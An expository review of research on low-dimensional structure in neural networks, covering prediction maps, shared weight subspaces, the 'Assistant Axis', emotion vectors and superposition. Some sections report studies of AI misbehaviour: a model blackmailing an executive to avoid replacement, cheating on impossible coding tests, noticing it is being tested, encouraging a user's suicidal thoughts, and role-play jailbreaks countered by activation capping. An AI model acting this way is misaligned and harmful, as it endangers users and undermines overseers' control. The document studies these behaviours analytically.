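Step 1 uses a logarithm because multiplying overlaps across many pictures gives a number close to zero, even for similar models. Suppose two models overlap by 0.99 on every picture and two others by only 0.5. Over 50,000 pictures, both products are practically zero, so a distance based on the product would be practically the same for both pairs. Averaging the negative logarithms instead gives 0.01 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second.

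Unlike ordinary PCA, intensive PCA can produce negative eigenvalues. For example, three models might assign one picture probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) across two classes. The middle model is at distance 0.112 from each of the others, which are 0.511 apart. If these distances are squared lengths, they would form a triangle with sides of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.71, which is impossible because the two short sides add up to less than the long one. Intensive PCA represents the distances with two axes, whose eigenvalues are 0.255 and −0.011. Separation along the axis with the negative eigenvalue is subtracted from the squared distance, much as time is in special relativity. With all the axes included, the map reproduces every distance exactly.

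For CIFAR-10, three axes account for 76% of the "explained stress" and fifty account for 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 models and a thousand classes, the corresponding figures were 84% and 96%.

Explained stress is a more forgiving measure than explained variance. For $d$ axes it is

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\Lambda_k^2}{\sum_k\Lambda_k^2}},$$

where the $\Lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues. Squaring makes a long tail of small eigenvalues nearly vanish. With one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, the first axis has 50% of the total variance but 90% of the explained stress. So the percentages establish that a few axes preserve the large-scale layout of the models, but they say little about how much fine detail the remaining axes hold.

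Some of the agreement is also to be expected, because nearly all the networks start and finish in similar places. They start close to "ignorance", where every class has equal probability. They finish close to the correct labels because the calculation uses the training pictures, which most of the networks learn almost perfectly. Their accuracy on new pictures differs widely, with a median error of 9.6% for the large residual networks and 39.7% for the fully connected ones.

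The networks take similar paths from ignorance to truth, but not the shortest path, so their shared endpoints don't explain the similarity. Mao and colleagues compared the networks at equal progress towards the truth, so that differences in learning speed would not count as differences in path. Architecture visibly affected the path, while the optimiser and regularisation had little effect. A larger network followed much the same path as a smaller one of similar design, but moved further along it with each update. Mao and colleagues also started some networks far from the usual starting point by first fitting them to random labels. When these networks were trained on the true labels, they soon joined the others.

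### The task as the cause

Deep networks can fit even random labels, so their possible predictions fill the whole space. The earlier explanation for low-dimensional behaviour, that a smooth model has little freedom left once a few predictions are fixed, therefore does not apply to them. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) separate the model manifold, which contains all of a network's possible predictions, from the training manifold, which contains only those it makes on the way to a solution. They argue that the training manifold is thin because of the task.

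The evidence starts with linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. When trained on the same pictures, they cover a region much like that of the deep networks, although they never fit the data perfectly. In the combined map, two axes account for about 71% of the explained stress. Axes computed from the linear networks alone represent the whole collection almost as well, but they represent the deep networks by themselves somewhat less well.

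Linear networks are simple enough to solve. Let $r_t$ be the list of errors after $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$. Then

$$r_t=(I-\alpha K)^t\,r_0,\qquad K=XX^\top/n,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the $n$ inputs. Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha\lambda$ at every step. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and $\alpha=0.5$. After ten steps the network has removed 99.9% of the error along the first eigenvector, 40% along the second and 5% along the third. Its path so far is almost flat, because it has hardly moved in the third direction.

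Mao and colleagues find that three quantities control the dimension of the training manifold:

- The eigenvalues of the data can fall off quickly or slowly. If they fall quickly, as in the example, a few directions hold most of the movement.
- The target can be large or small relative to the starting weights. Networks with tiny starting weights all begin with nearly the same errors and follow nearly the same curve. Larger starting weights scatter the starting points and fill in the tail of the spectrum.
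- Training can be short or long. After a thousand steps the network in the example has removed more than 99% of the error along the third eigenvector too, so its path now extends in all three directions.

Real data tend to have steep spectra. Mao and colleagues show this for the pixels of CIFAR-10, recordings of birds, and text. The text result is the least convincing, because they measured the spectrum after passing the text through BERT, a trained language model that may itself have shaped the spectrum.

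The derivation covers linear models, kernel methods and some variants of gradient descent. For deep networks it is only an analogy, though a good one because the two maps are so similar. The derivation also weakens any general claim that a few directions suffice. If the dimension depends on the task and the length of training, a network that learns to recognise ten kinds of picture is a poor guide to a language model trained on a large part of the internet. The language model may also have a low-dimensional training manifold, but we would have to measure it to know.

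### Shared directions in the weights

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the bolder proposal that the weights of networks with the same architecture end up in the same low-dimensional subspace at each layer, whatever the networks learn. In an earlier version, they wrote that this happens "regardless of initialization, task, or domain". The October 2026 revision has more experiments and qualifications.

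Much of the evidence comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which specialise a pretrained model. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only an added product $BA$, where $B$ has few columns and $A$ has equally few rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, that means adjusting 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A single adapter is therefore low-dimensional by design, but 500 of them need not have any directions in common, and the 8,000 rows of their $A$ matrices could span all 4,096 dimensions.

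The algorithm applies PCA to one layer at a time, with an option to decompose more than one side of the weight matrices. In its simplest form, it stacks the rows of the layer's weight matrices from all the models, subtracts the average row, and computes the singular value decomposition. It keeps either a fixed number of directions, often 16, or enough to reach a chosen share of the variance. Projecting a model's weights onto these directions gives a compressed copy, and the test is whether the copy still works. The hardest version of the test excludes the tested model when finding the directions.

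| Models | Starting weights | Score of the originals | Score of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, left out | One shared base model | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Vision transformers, included | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Vision transformers, left out | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 networks, left out | Random, separate for each | 81.0% | 77.9% |

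The scores for the adapters measure overlap with reference answers, and the other scores measure image-classification accuracy. As a control, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt the adapters from the leftover directions instead of the leading ones, and performance dropped sharply. So the leading directions contain something that the adapters' performance depends on.

The copies' score rose with the number of adapters used to find those directions, from 55.8 with 50 adapters to 66.1 with 150 and 71.9 with 250. Kaushik and colleagues see diminishing returns as the search converges on a shared subspace. But 50 adapters already supply 800 rows per matrix, which is a lot of data for finding 16 directions. The slow improvement could reflect noisy estimates, or each new batch of tasks could be adding directions that the earlier ones lacked.

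For the 50 LLaMA-3 models, each with 8 billion parameters, Kaushik and colleagues rely on the shape of the spectrum, pointing out that most eigenvalues are below 0.001. If these are shares of the variance, as in their other plots, that is a weak test. Most rows in this model have 4,096 entries, so even if the variance were spread equally across all directions, each would have a share of about 0.00024.

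### A common starting point

Most of these models share a base model with others in the comparison. The revised paper lists its roughly 500 vision transformers, which have names like "finetune-cats" and "brain-tumor-44", as fine-tuned models based on a checkpoint that Google released. The LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of one original, and the Mistral adapters all modify the same base. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the models may share directions simply because they started from the same weights.

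This effect can be strong even when the models have learned nothing in common. Suppose 500 models each consist of the same starting vector, of length 100, plus a private change of length 1, with all the private changes perpendicular to the start and to one another. PCA without centring still finds one direction that accounts for 99.99% of the total squared length. If we subtract the average model first, the remaining variance is spread evenly over 499 directions, with 0.2% in each.

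Subtracting the average row, unlike subtracting the average model, leaves the pretrained matrix in the data, and every fine-tuned model contributes a nearly identical copy of it. This objection applies to the plots for the LLaMA models, which show 300 components for only 50 models. That is possible only if the data points are rows of matrices rather than whole models.

The accuracy of the copies doesn't remove the difficulty, because the method doesn't change the first and last layers. A copied vision transformer keeps the final layer that was fitted to its own task. A useful test would compare the copy with the original pretrained network with that same final layer attached. If the pretrained network scored nearly as well, the shared directions would have added little.

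This objection applies only partly to the adapters, because an adapter stores the change to the base model and not the pretrained weights. But all 500 changes apply to the same base and use the same coordinates. Also, $A$ usually starts as random numbers and $B$ as zeros, so adapters that began from the same random $A$ might resemble one another for that reason alone. Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that the stored matrices are not unique. For any invertible matrix $R$, the pairs $(B,A)$ and $(BR,R^{-1}A)$ give the same product, so the analysis describes the particular pair that training produced. They suggest repeating it on the product $BA$, which does not have this ambiguity.

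A shared starting point matters because networks that have one also share an ordering of their internal units. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with the weights into and out of them, changes the weight matrices but not what the network computes. A layer with $n$ units has $n!$ such orderings, and nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same one. A transformer's residual stream can be changed in even more ways, because any rotation of it, with the weights adjusted to match, preserves the computation. The five small transformers compared in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* did differ by something close to a rotation. Independently trained transformers could therefore have learned the same thing and still show no common subspace in their raw weights, whereas models fine-tuned from the same network would show one even if their new skills had little in common.

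The theory in the revised paper has the same problem. Under one theorem, two networks trained on samples from the same source will have similar subspaces at each layer, provided that training selects the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most. Kaushik and colleagues describe that condition as an assumption, unproven for general nonlinear networks. For deeper layers, the theorem also requires that if two networks have similar subspaces at one layer, the inputs to the next layer have similar covariance matrices. Swapping units breaks this second condition, because it leaves the first layer's subspace unchanged but reorders the rows and columns of the covariance matrix of the second layer's inputs.

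### Networks trained from scratch

The revised paper includes networks that do not share starting weights. The main test uses nine networks with a standard convolutional design, ResNet-50. Each was trained from its own random weights on a different dataset, with datasets ranging from faces and street-view digits to medical scans. Copies of left-out networks, built from enough directions to hold 80% of the variance, averaged 77.9% accuracy across five datasets, compared with 81.0% for the originals. The average was 56.7% at 60% of the variance and 80.9% at 95%.

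This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it appears, because the shared directions cover much less than a layer's weights. A convolutional layer consists of many small grids of numbers, called kernels, one for each pair of input and output channels. Kaushik and colleagues treat each kernel as a separate data point. A 3×3 kernel has nine numbers, so they look for shared directions in a space of only nine dimensions. A 1×1 kernel is a single number and cannot be compressed this way, and such kernels hold just over half of a ResNet-50's convolutional weights.

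Within those limits, networks trained on medical scans and networks trained on animal photographs seem to build their kernels from the same couple of spatial patterns. A ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3×3 kernels, and at the 80% threshold the compressed version uses 2.1 million coefficients, an average of fewer than two per kernel instead of nine. The method also avoids the problem of unit order, since swapping units only reorders the list of kernels. But it still leaves millions of coefficients that set how strongly each channel feeds each other channel, and they must contain much of what distinguishes one network from another.

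Twenty StyleGAN2 image generators, most of them apparently independent, give a similar result for 3×3 kernels. The compressed versions score almost the same as the originals on a standard measure of image quality, although the typical pixel differs by about a tenth of the full brightness range.

Only one of the from-scratch tests analyses whole weight matrices. It uses 20 small networks, each generating one three-dimensional shape. Kaushik and colleagues kept 95% of the variance and included the tested network when finding the directions, and both choices make that network easier to copy accurately. The average distance from the true shape still rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with wide variation between shapes. They regard these small collections as stress tests because all of them score low on their own measure of a collection's suitability. They leave separating the effects of initialisation,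 data and architecture to future work. The hypothesis therefore remains open for large transformers trained independently.

### Scores and answers

One can also ignore the inside of the models and compare only what they get right or how they answer. For benchmarks, the table has a row for each model and a column for each test. Suppose there are $m$ tests, standardised, and every pair has the same positive correlation $\rho$. The first component then holds a share

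$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

of the variance. For ten tests with a correlation of 0.8, that is 82%. With a correlation of 0.2 it is only 28%. A dominant first component therefore restates the fact that models good at one test tend to be good at the others. The choice of models affects this a great deal. A mixture of tiny and enormous models will produce high correlations, since the large ones win at nearly everything, while a group of equally strong models may differ in many unrelated ways.

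Questions without a correct answer remove the influence of overall ability. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 stories about disputed property to 108 people in China and 24 language model configurations. In one story, a person makes a necklace from someone else's gold. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants. Xiao and colleagues ran PCA on the people's answers and then placed the models' answers on the same axes.

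People's judgements varied along many dimensions. The first three components explain only 28.9% of the variance, and it takes 18 to explain 80%. The models varied less than the people on all 18 axes, with a total variance 32.6% as large. They also agreed with one another more than people did, with an average similarity of 0.83 between two models and 0.70 between two people.

This shows that the models are more alike, not that they vary along fewer directions. If the spread shrinks equally in every direction, the variance falls but the number of dimensions stays the same. Xiao and colleagues also chose the axes to fit people, so any disagreement peculiar to the models would be partly hidden. Some of the shrinkage may also come from how the models answered. They divided the points more evenly among the claimants than people did, and answers close to an even split can differ less from one another.

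## The case from activations

Researchers look at activations to see what changes inside a model when it stops sounding like a helpful assistant and starts sounding like a prophet. Comparing whole networks tells us little about this. Studies of activations provide the best evidence that a few directions organise a language model, and they concern the model's character and tone more than its knowledge.

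A base model can continue text in almost anyone's voice. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers requests and give it its usual character, though it can still play others when asked. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how the activations change from one character to another.

### From 275 roles to a persona space

They used three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The procedure had four steps.

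1. Collect responses. With help from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from gamer and oracle to hive. Each role had five system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Under every prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, for instance how it views people who take credit for others' work. That makes 1,200 responses per role.
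2. Filter them. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, decided whether each response was full role-play (the model never mentions being an AI), partial role-play (it still calls itself an AI but shows some of the role's attributes) or no role-play. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses without role-play. They treated full and partial role-play separately and required at least ten responses of a kind, so one role could give two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".
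3. Average them. The mean of the residual stream at the middle layer, over all the tokens of all the responses that passed, is the role vector.
4. Subtract the average role vector from each one and run PCA.

They did the same with 240 character traits, such as calm, dramatic or bitter. Each trait vector is the difference between the mean activations for prompts that encourage the trait and for prompts that discourage it.

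| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of the variance among roles | Components for 70% among traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

Each vector has several thousand coordinates, but PCA cannot find more components than there are vectors, so the number of components should be compared with a few hundred. Four is still very few by that measure. The count for the largest of the three models, nineteen, is less striking.

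Each model has its own coordinates, so Lu and colleagues could not compare the components directly and compared the roles' positions instead. In each model, they computed the cosine similarity between each role vector and PC1 (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular). The correlation between two models' lists of similarities was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans are at one end of PC1, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other.

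The three models agree closely only on PC1. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 runs from collective beings (swarm, hive) to fallible individuals (teenager, amateur), with a correlation of 0.89 between the two models. Gemma's PC2 looks more like a contrast between informal and systematic, and correlates with the others at less than 0.61. For PC3, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to either.

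### What averaging removes

The averaging in step 3 has a large effect on these numbers. In a single response, the activations depend heavily on the subject and on how the sentences run, and the speaker's character may be a small part of the total. (For this reason among others, PC1 of raw activations need not have anything to do with character.) Let $h_{rq}$ be the average activation over role $r$'s response to question $q$, and split it into parts:

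$$h_{rq}=\mu+a_r+b_q+e_{rq}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_r$ is the effect of the role, $b_q$ is the effect of the question, and $e_{rq}$ is everything else. Averaging over all the questions replaces $b_q$ with its mean $\bar b$. The questions are the same for every role, so $\bar b$ is too, and centring removes it. Averaging does not remove $e_{rq}$ completely, but if $e_{rq}$ varies independently from one response to the next, the variance of its average is inversely proportional to the number of responses.

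Suppose roles account for 1% of the variance between single responses, questions for 49% and everything else for 50%. Averaging 1,200 responses per role reduces the variance from everything else to 50/1,200, or about 0.04, while the variance from roles stays at 1. Roles then account for 96% of the variance in the data given to PCA.

The judge's filter makes the cancellation less exact, because it can reject different questions for different roles. In the same example, a role vector built from only ten responses, the minimum allowed, could contain 99/10 units of variance from content, nearly ten times as much as from the role. Averaging also preserves anything that regularly accompanies a role. If the bard answers in verse and the analyst in numbered lists, then verse and lists are part of $a_r$, and PC1 may partly separate writing styles.

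The 70% is therefore a share of the differences between average characters. Lu and colleagues also tested how much of the model's ordinary activity the same space covers, using 18,777 assistant responses to real chat messages. The components of persona space accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in those activations, depending on the model. That is a large share for directions that came from different data, but at least 66% of the variance lies outside them. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects content and syntax.

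### Where the assistant falls

To find the default assistant's place among the roles, Lu and colleagues asked the same 240 questions with no system prompt or with neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself". They averaged the activations and projected the average onto the components. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the assistant was only 0.03 from one end of PC1. On each of the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. PC1 runs from the assistant to the characters least like it, even though PCA had no labels for which roles resemble an assistant.

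This led them to define the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the mean of all the full role-play vectors. They call this a contrast vector, and it is a difference in means, like the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with PC1 is above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model and above 0.60 at all layers. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so this similarity is well above chance. But the two directions are not the same. At a cosine of 0.71, the angle between them is about 45 degrees, and half of the squared length of one vector is perpendicular to the other.

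In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three main models, PC1 did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from others, and the default assistant did not fall at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore advise anyone repeating the work to use the contrast vector. This is sensible in practice, but any two groups with different averages have a contrast vector, so finding one does not show that it is a main axis of variation. Only the PCA result supports that claim, and it held in the three main models but not in Llama 3.1 70B.

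### The axis before post-training

Post-training may not have created the axis. Lu and colleagues ran the finished Gemma model's role-play responses through the base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components of the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. (Vectors for the same role also had similarities above 0.99, but if that comparison used the vectors before centring, most of the agreement could come from the mean shared by all roles.) The base model's activations therefore already separate the characters along nearly the same directions. Because the finished model wrote the text, the result does not show that the base model would produce these characters unprompted.

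Steering base models hints at what the axis represented before assistant training. Lu and colleagues took the contrast vectors from the assistant-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B, added them to the activations of the base models, and let the models complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and much less often described a religious or spiritual purpose. They also claimed more agreeable traits. Assistant training seems to have reused a direction that already represented helpful humans.

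### Steering the character and holding it in place

Lu and colleagues steered the finished models away from the assistant while asking them questions like "Who are you?". They gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models normally play these roles while still calling themselves an AI, but they did so less as the steering grew stronger. When playing an economist, Qwen normally answers that Alibaba developed it, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma took on nonhuman characters more often than human ones, while Llama took on both equally often. At extreme strengths, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

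Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to misuse. The researchers tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, they succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same requests without a jailbreak got a harmful response at most 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant substantially reduced the harmful responses, and the model usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Steering along PC1 had similar effects in the three main models.

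Lu and colleagues also tracked the models' positions along the axis without steering, in conversations of up to 15 turns with other models playing the users. Coding and writing mostly kept the models near the assistant end, although Gemma drifted somewhat on writing tasks. Conversations about emotional troubles or the AI's own nature moved the models away from that end. The latest user message predicted the position of the next response fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous response ($R^2$ of 0.10), so the models' positions seem to depend more on the current message than on gradual drift.

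Position on the axis also partly predicted misbehaviour. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role and then made a harmful request. The model's position after the first turn had a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 with the rate of harmful responses, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Distance from the assistant shows that the model has taken on another character, but not which one. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model complied with harmful requests more often as a demon.

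The practical product of the study is activation capping, which leaves the model alone unless it strays too far. For a unit vector $v$ along the axis and a threshold $\tau$, the rule is

$$h\to h-v\,\min(h^\top v-\tau,\,0).$$

If $\tau=5$ and the activation's position along $v$ is 8, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, and the rule adds $2v$, which brings the position up to 5. The part of the activation perpendicular to $v$ doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-play data and found that they had to cap several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

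With these settings, harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping along PC1 worked less well. In one simulated conversation, Llama without capping eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping on, the model recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

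This is an impressive effect for a single direction per layer, but the reported 60% reduction is probably a little too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by their results on the same tests. The jailbreaks originally worked at least 65% of the time, so even after a 60% reduction more than a quarter of attempts still succeed. The models were also mid-sized and ran without the step-by-step reasoning that the strongest current models use.

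### Emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to emotional tone in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. Anthropic's researchers had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. Each story was about a character feeling the emotion, but the model was told not to name it or use a direct synonym. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions. Because every emotion's stories covered the same topics, the subtraction cancels the effect of topic, just as the effect of the questions cancels in the study of roles.

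To clean the emotion vectors further, they ran PCA on emotionally neutral dialogues, took enough components to account for half the variance, and removed those directions from the vectors. They then ran PCA on the 171 cleaned vectors. PC1 accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PC2 accounts for 15% and separates serene and reflective states from angry or playful ones.

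Psychologists have long described emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, PC1 correlated with valence at 0.81 and PC2 with arousal at 0.66. At some layers, arousal was spread over PC2 and PC3. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this geometry surprising and expect a simple model of word meanings to show something similar. Whether the vectors influence what the model does is a more interesting question.

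One test used 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to defrauding elderly people. The model chose between pairs of activities, and its choices determined each activity's Elo score, a type of rating used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the same vector had predicted the model's unsteered preferences.

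In another test, the model played an office assistant who learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. (The final version too often recognised the situation as a test.) Sofroniew and colleagues then steered with a push one-twentieth as long as a typical activation:

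| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate", or towards "calm" | 0% |

On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In at least one such case, the cheating model's text showed no sign of desperation.

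These are large effects from single directions, but the directions are individual emotion vectors, not the principal components. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate, though they would have had opposite effects if valence alone governed the behaviour. A mild push towards anger increased blackmail, while a strong one led the model to tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage. Two components summarise well how the emotions are arranged, but predicting behaviour requires knowing which emotion is involved.

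Emotional content also takes up more than one small set of directions. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of emotion vectors for the current speaker and another for the other party. The two sets are nearly perpendicular, although the emotions are arranged in much the same way within each.

The effect of post-training on tone does look simple. Just before answering, the post-trained model had higher activations than the base model for brooding, reflective and gloomy emotions, and lower ones for playful and enthusiastic emotions. The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally difficult prompts, as if training had applied the same shift regardless of the prompt. This comparison used the same emotion vectors for both models, on the assumption that the vectors had the same meaning in each.

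### The same emotions in open models

Anthropic did not release its code or stories, so others rebuilt the pipeline. The most complete attempt is Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. PC1 explained 26.7% of the variance and PC2 13.4%. Hollowell also noticed that the original study gives its own shares as 26% and 15% in one place and 27% and 14% in others. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models, with nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200.

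| Study | Model | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two small models are the best that van der Ben and colleagues found at any layer, while the others come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through, so the table makes the small models look somewhat better than it should. Valence is still the leading component in every case.

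Some of that structure is already present in the model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens at the input, before any processing. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on these embeddings, the correlation was 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal, so the later layers add most of the structure related to arousal.

Arousal is much less dependable. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, slightly higher than the original, but does not count it as a replication because it appears only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, PC2 no longer corresponded to arousal in two out of three cases. This is probably because PC2 and PC3 explain nearly equal shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%. If two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane fits the data equally well, so when they are close, a small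 change in the data can rotate the components a long way.

The correlations also depend on the stories used. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, both models reached arousal correlations above 0.4 on stories written by Gemma, but neither exceeded 0.21 on stories written by Apertus. They also found that the direction of valence changes through the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, PC1 tracked valence early and then largely stopped, while in Apertus-8B it started only in the second half.

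In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the preference experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 171 emotion vectors, 139 correlated with the model's preferences at more than 0.3 in either direction. However, the steering result was −0.962, the opposite sign from Anthropic's 0.85. Steering with emotions that went with liking an activity made the model like the steered activities less. Hong attributes this to Llama strongly suppressing unsafe activities under positive steering. But the effects were tiny. Steering with "content" lowered the average score by 4.6 points, while "blissful" raised it by 212 in Claude. Llama's scores covered a range only 3.6 times narrower, which is too small a difference to explain the gap. Hong also steered at a single layer, while Anthropic steered at several. The experiment shows that the vectors carry information about Llama's preferences, but it gives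 little reason to think that the vectors control those preferences.

### Thirty-two semantic axes

Valence and arousal resemble dimensions found earlier in ratings of words in general. In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard or fast–slow, and three dimensions summarised the ratings well: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) looked for the same structure in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

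In a modern survey, 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on 32 scales. The axis for each scale in activation space was the average difference between the activations for opposite words in ten pairs, such as good–bad and great–terrible. The projections of the 360 words onto these axes correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with coefficients between 0.3 and just over 0.8.

The 32 axes overlap a great deal. If they were unrelated, any three components would account for 3/32 of their variance, or 9.4%. The first three accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. When PCA was run on the 360 words' positions along the axes instead, the first three components accounted for over 70%. This second analysis captures only differences between words along those axes, so the first is the stricter test.

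Kozlowski and Boutyline point out that this PCA uses only 32 columns, one for each scale. The original psychologists chose 20 of the scales to cover a broad range of meaning, but 32 scales for common words are still a small sample of what a language model represents. Finding three components for these scales does not imply that there would be three for legal terms or programming errors. The model also matches the human survey most closely on the first component, which is evaluation in both. The second and third components do not match well individually, although the three together span a similar space in the model and the survey.

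The overlap between axes has consequences for steering. Adding $\alpha f$ to a word's activation $w$, where $f$ and $g$ are unit vectors along two axes, changes the word's position along $g$ by

$$(w+\alpha f)^\top g-w^\top g=\alpha\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the axes. If the cosine is 0.5, a push towards "beautiful" moves the word half as far towards "soft". Kozlowski and Boutyline checked whether this carries through to the output. They steered only the tokens of the word in question and then asked the model to choose between the two ends of another scale. The side effects were roughly proportional to the cosine between the axes, so steering "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it soft. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the intended effects, by a factor of about ten.

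## The opposing case: many features, curves and local regions

The studies of roles, emotions and word ratings found few components partly because researchers had chosen inputs that differ mainly in one way. Ordinary passages of text vary in thousands of ways, most of them irrelevant to any one sentence. A model may need to represent that a passage is in Portuguese, or that "Jordan" means the basketball player rather than the country. If each such property has its own direction, or needs something more complicated than a direction, no short list of directions can describe what the whole network does.

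### Superposition

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates could hold 4,096 features. According to the hypothesis of superposition, networks store many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write it as

$$x=\sum_i f_i\,v_i,\qquad |v_i^\top v_j|\le\delta\ \text{ for } i\ne j,$$

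where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on the current input. The sum has far more terms than $x$ has coordinates, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input.

A high-dimensional space has room for many nearly orthogonal directions. The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. In a space of that size, one could draw about 100,000 random directions before expecting a pair with a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

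The overlaps do have a cost. Reading off feature $i$ by projecting onto its direction gives

$$x^\top v_i=f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}f_j\,v_j^\top v_i,$$

and the second term is interference from the other features. If $k$ of them are active with strength 1 and the directions are random, its typical size is $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 20 active features that is 0.07, which a threshold can easily remove. With 1,000 it is 0.49, about half the strength of the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

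PCA is badly suited to finding features stored this way. A feature that appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$ contributes $s^2p(1-p)$ to the variance along its direction. If it appears on half of all tokens with strength 1, it contributes 0.25. A feature ten times as strong that appears on one token in 10,000 contributes only about 0.01, so PCA ranks it far lower, even though it may determine the prediction whenever it appears.

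PCA can also miss common features if their directions overlap. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, are equally common, and never occur together. The variance is then the same in every direction in the plane, so PCA singles out none of them. PCA also gives only two axes for the plane, too few to represent each of the three features separately.
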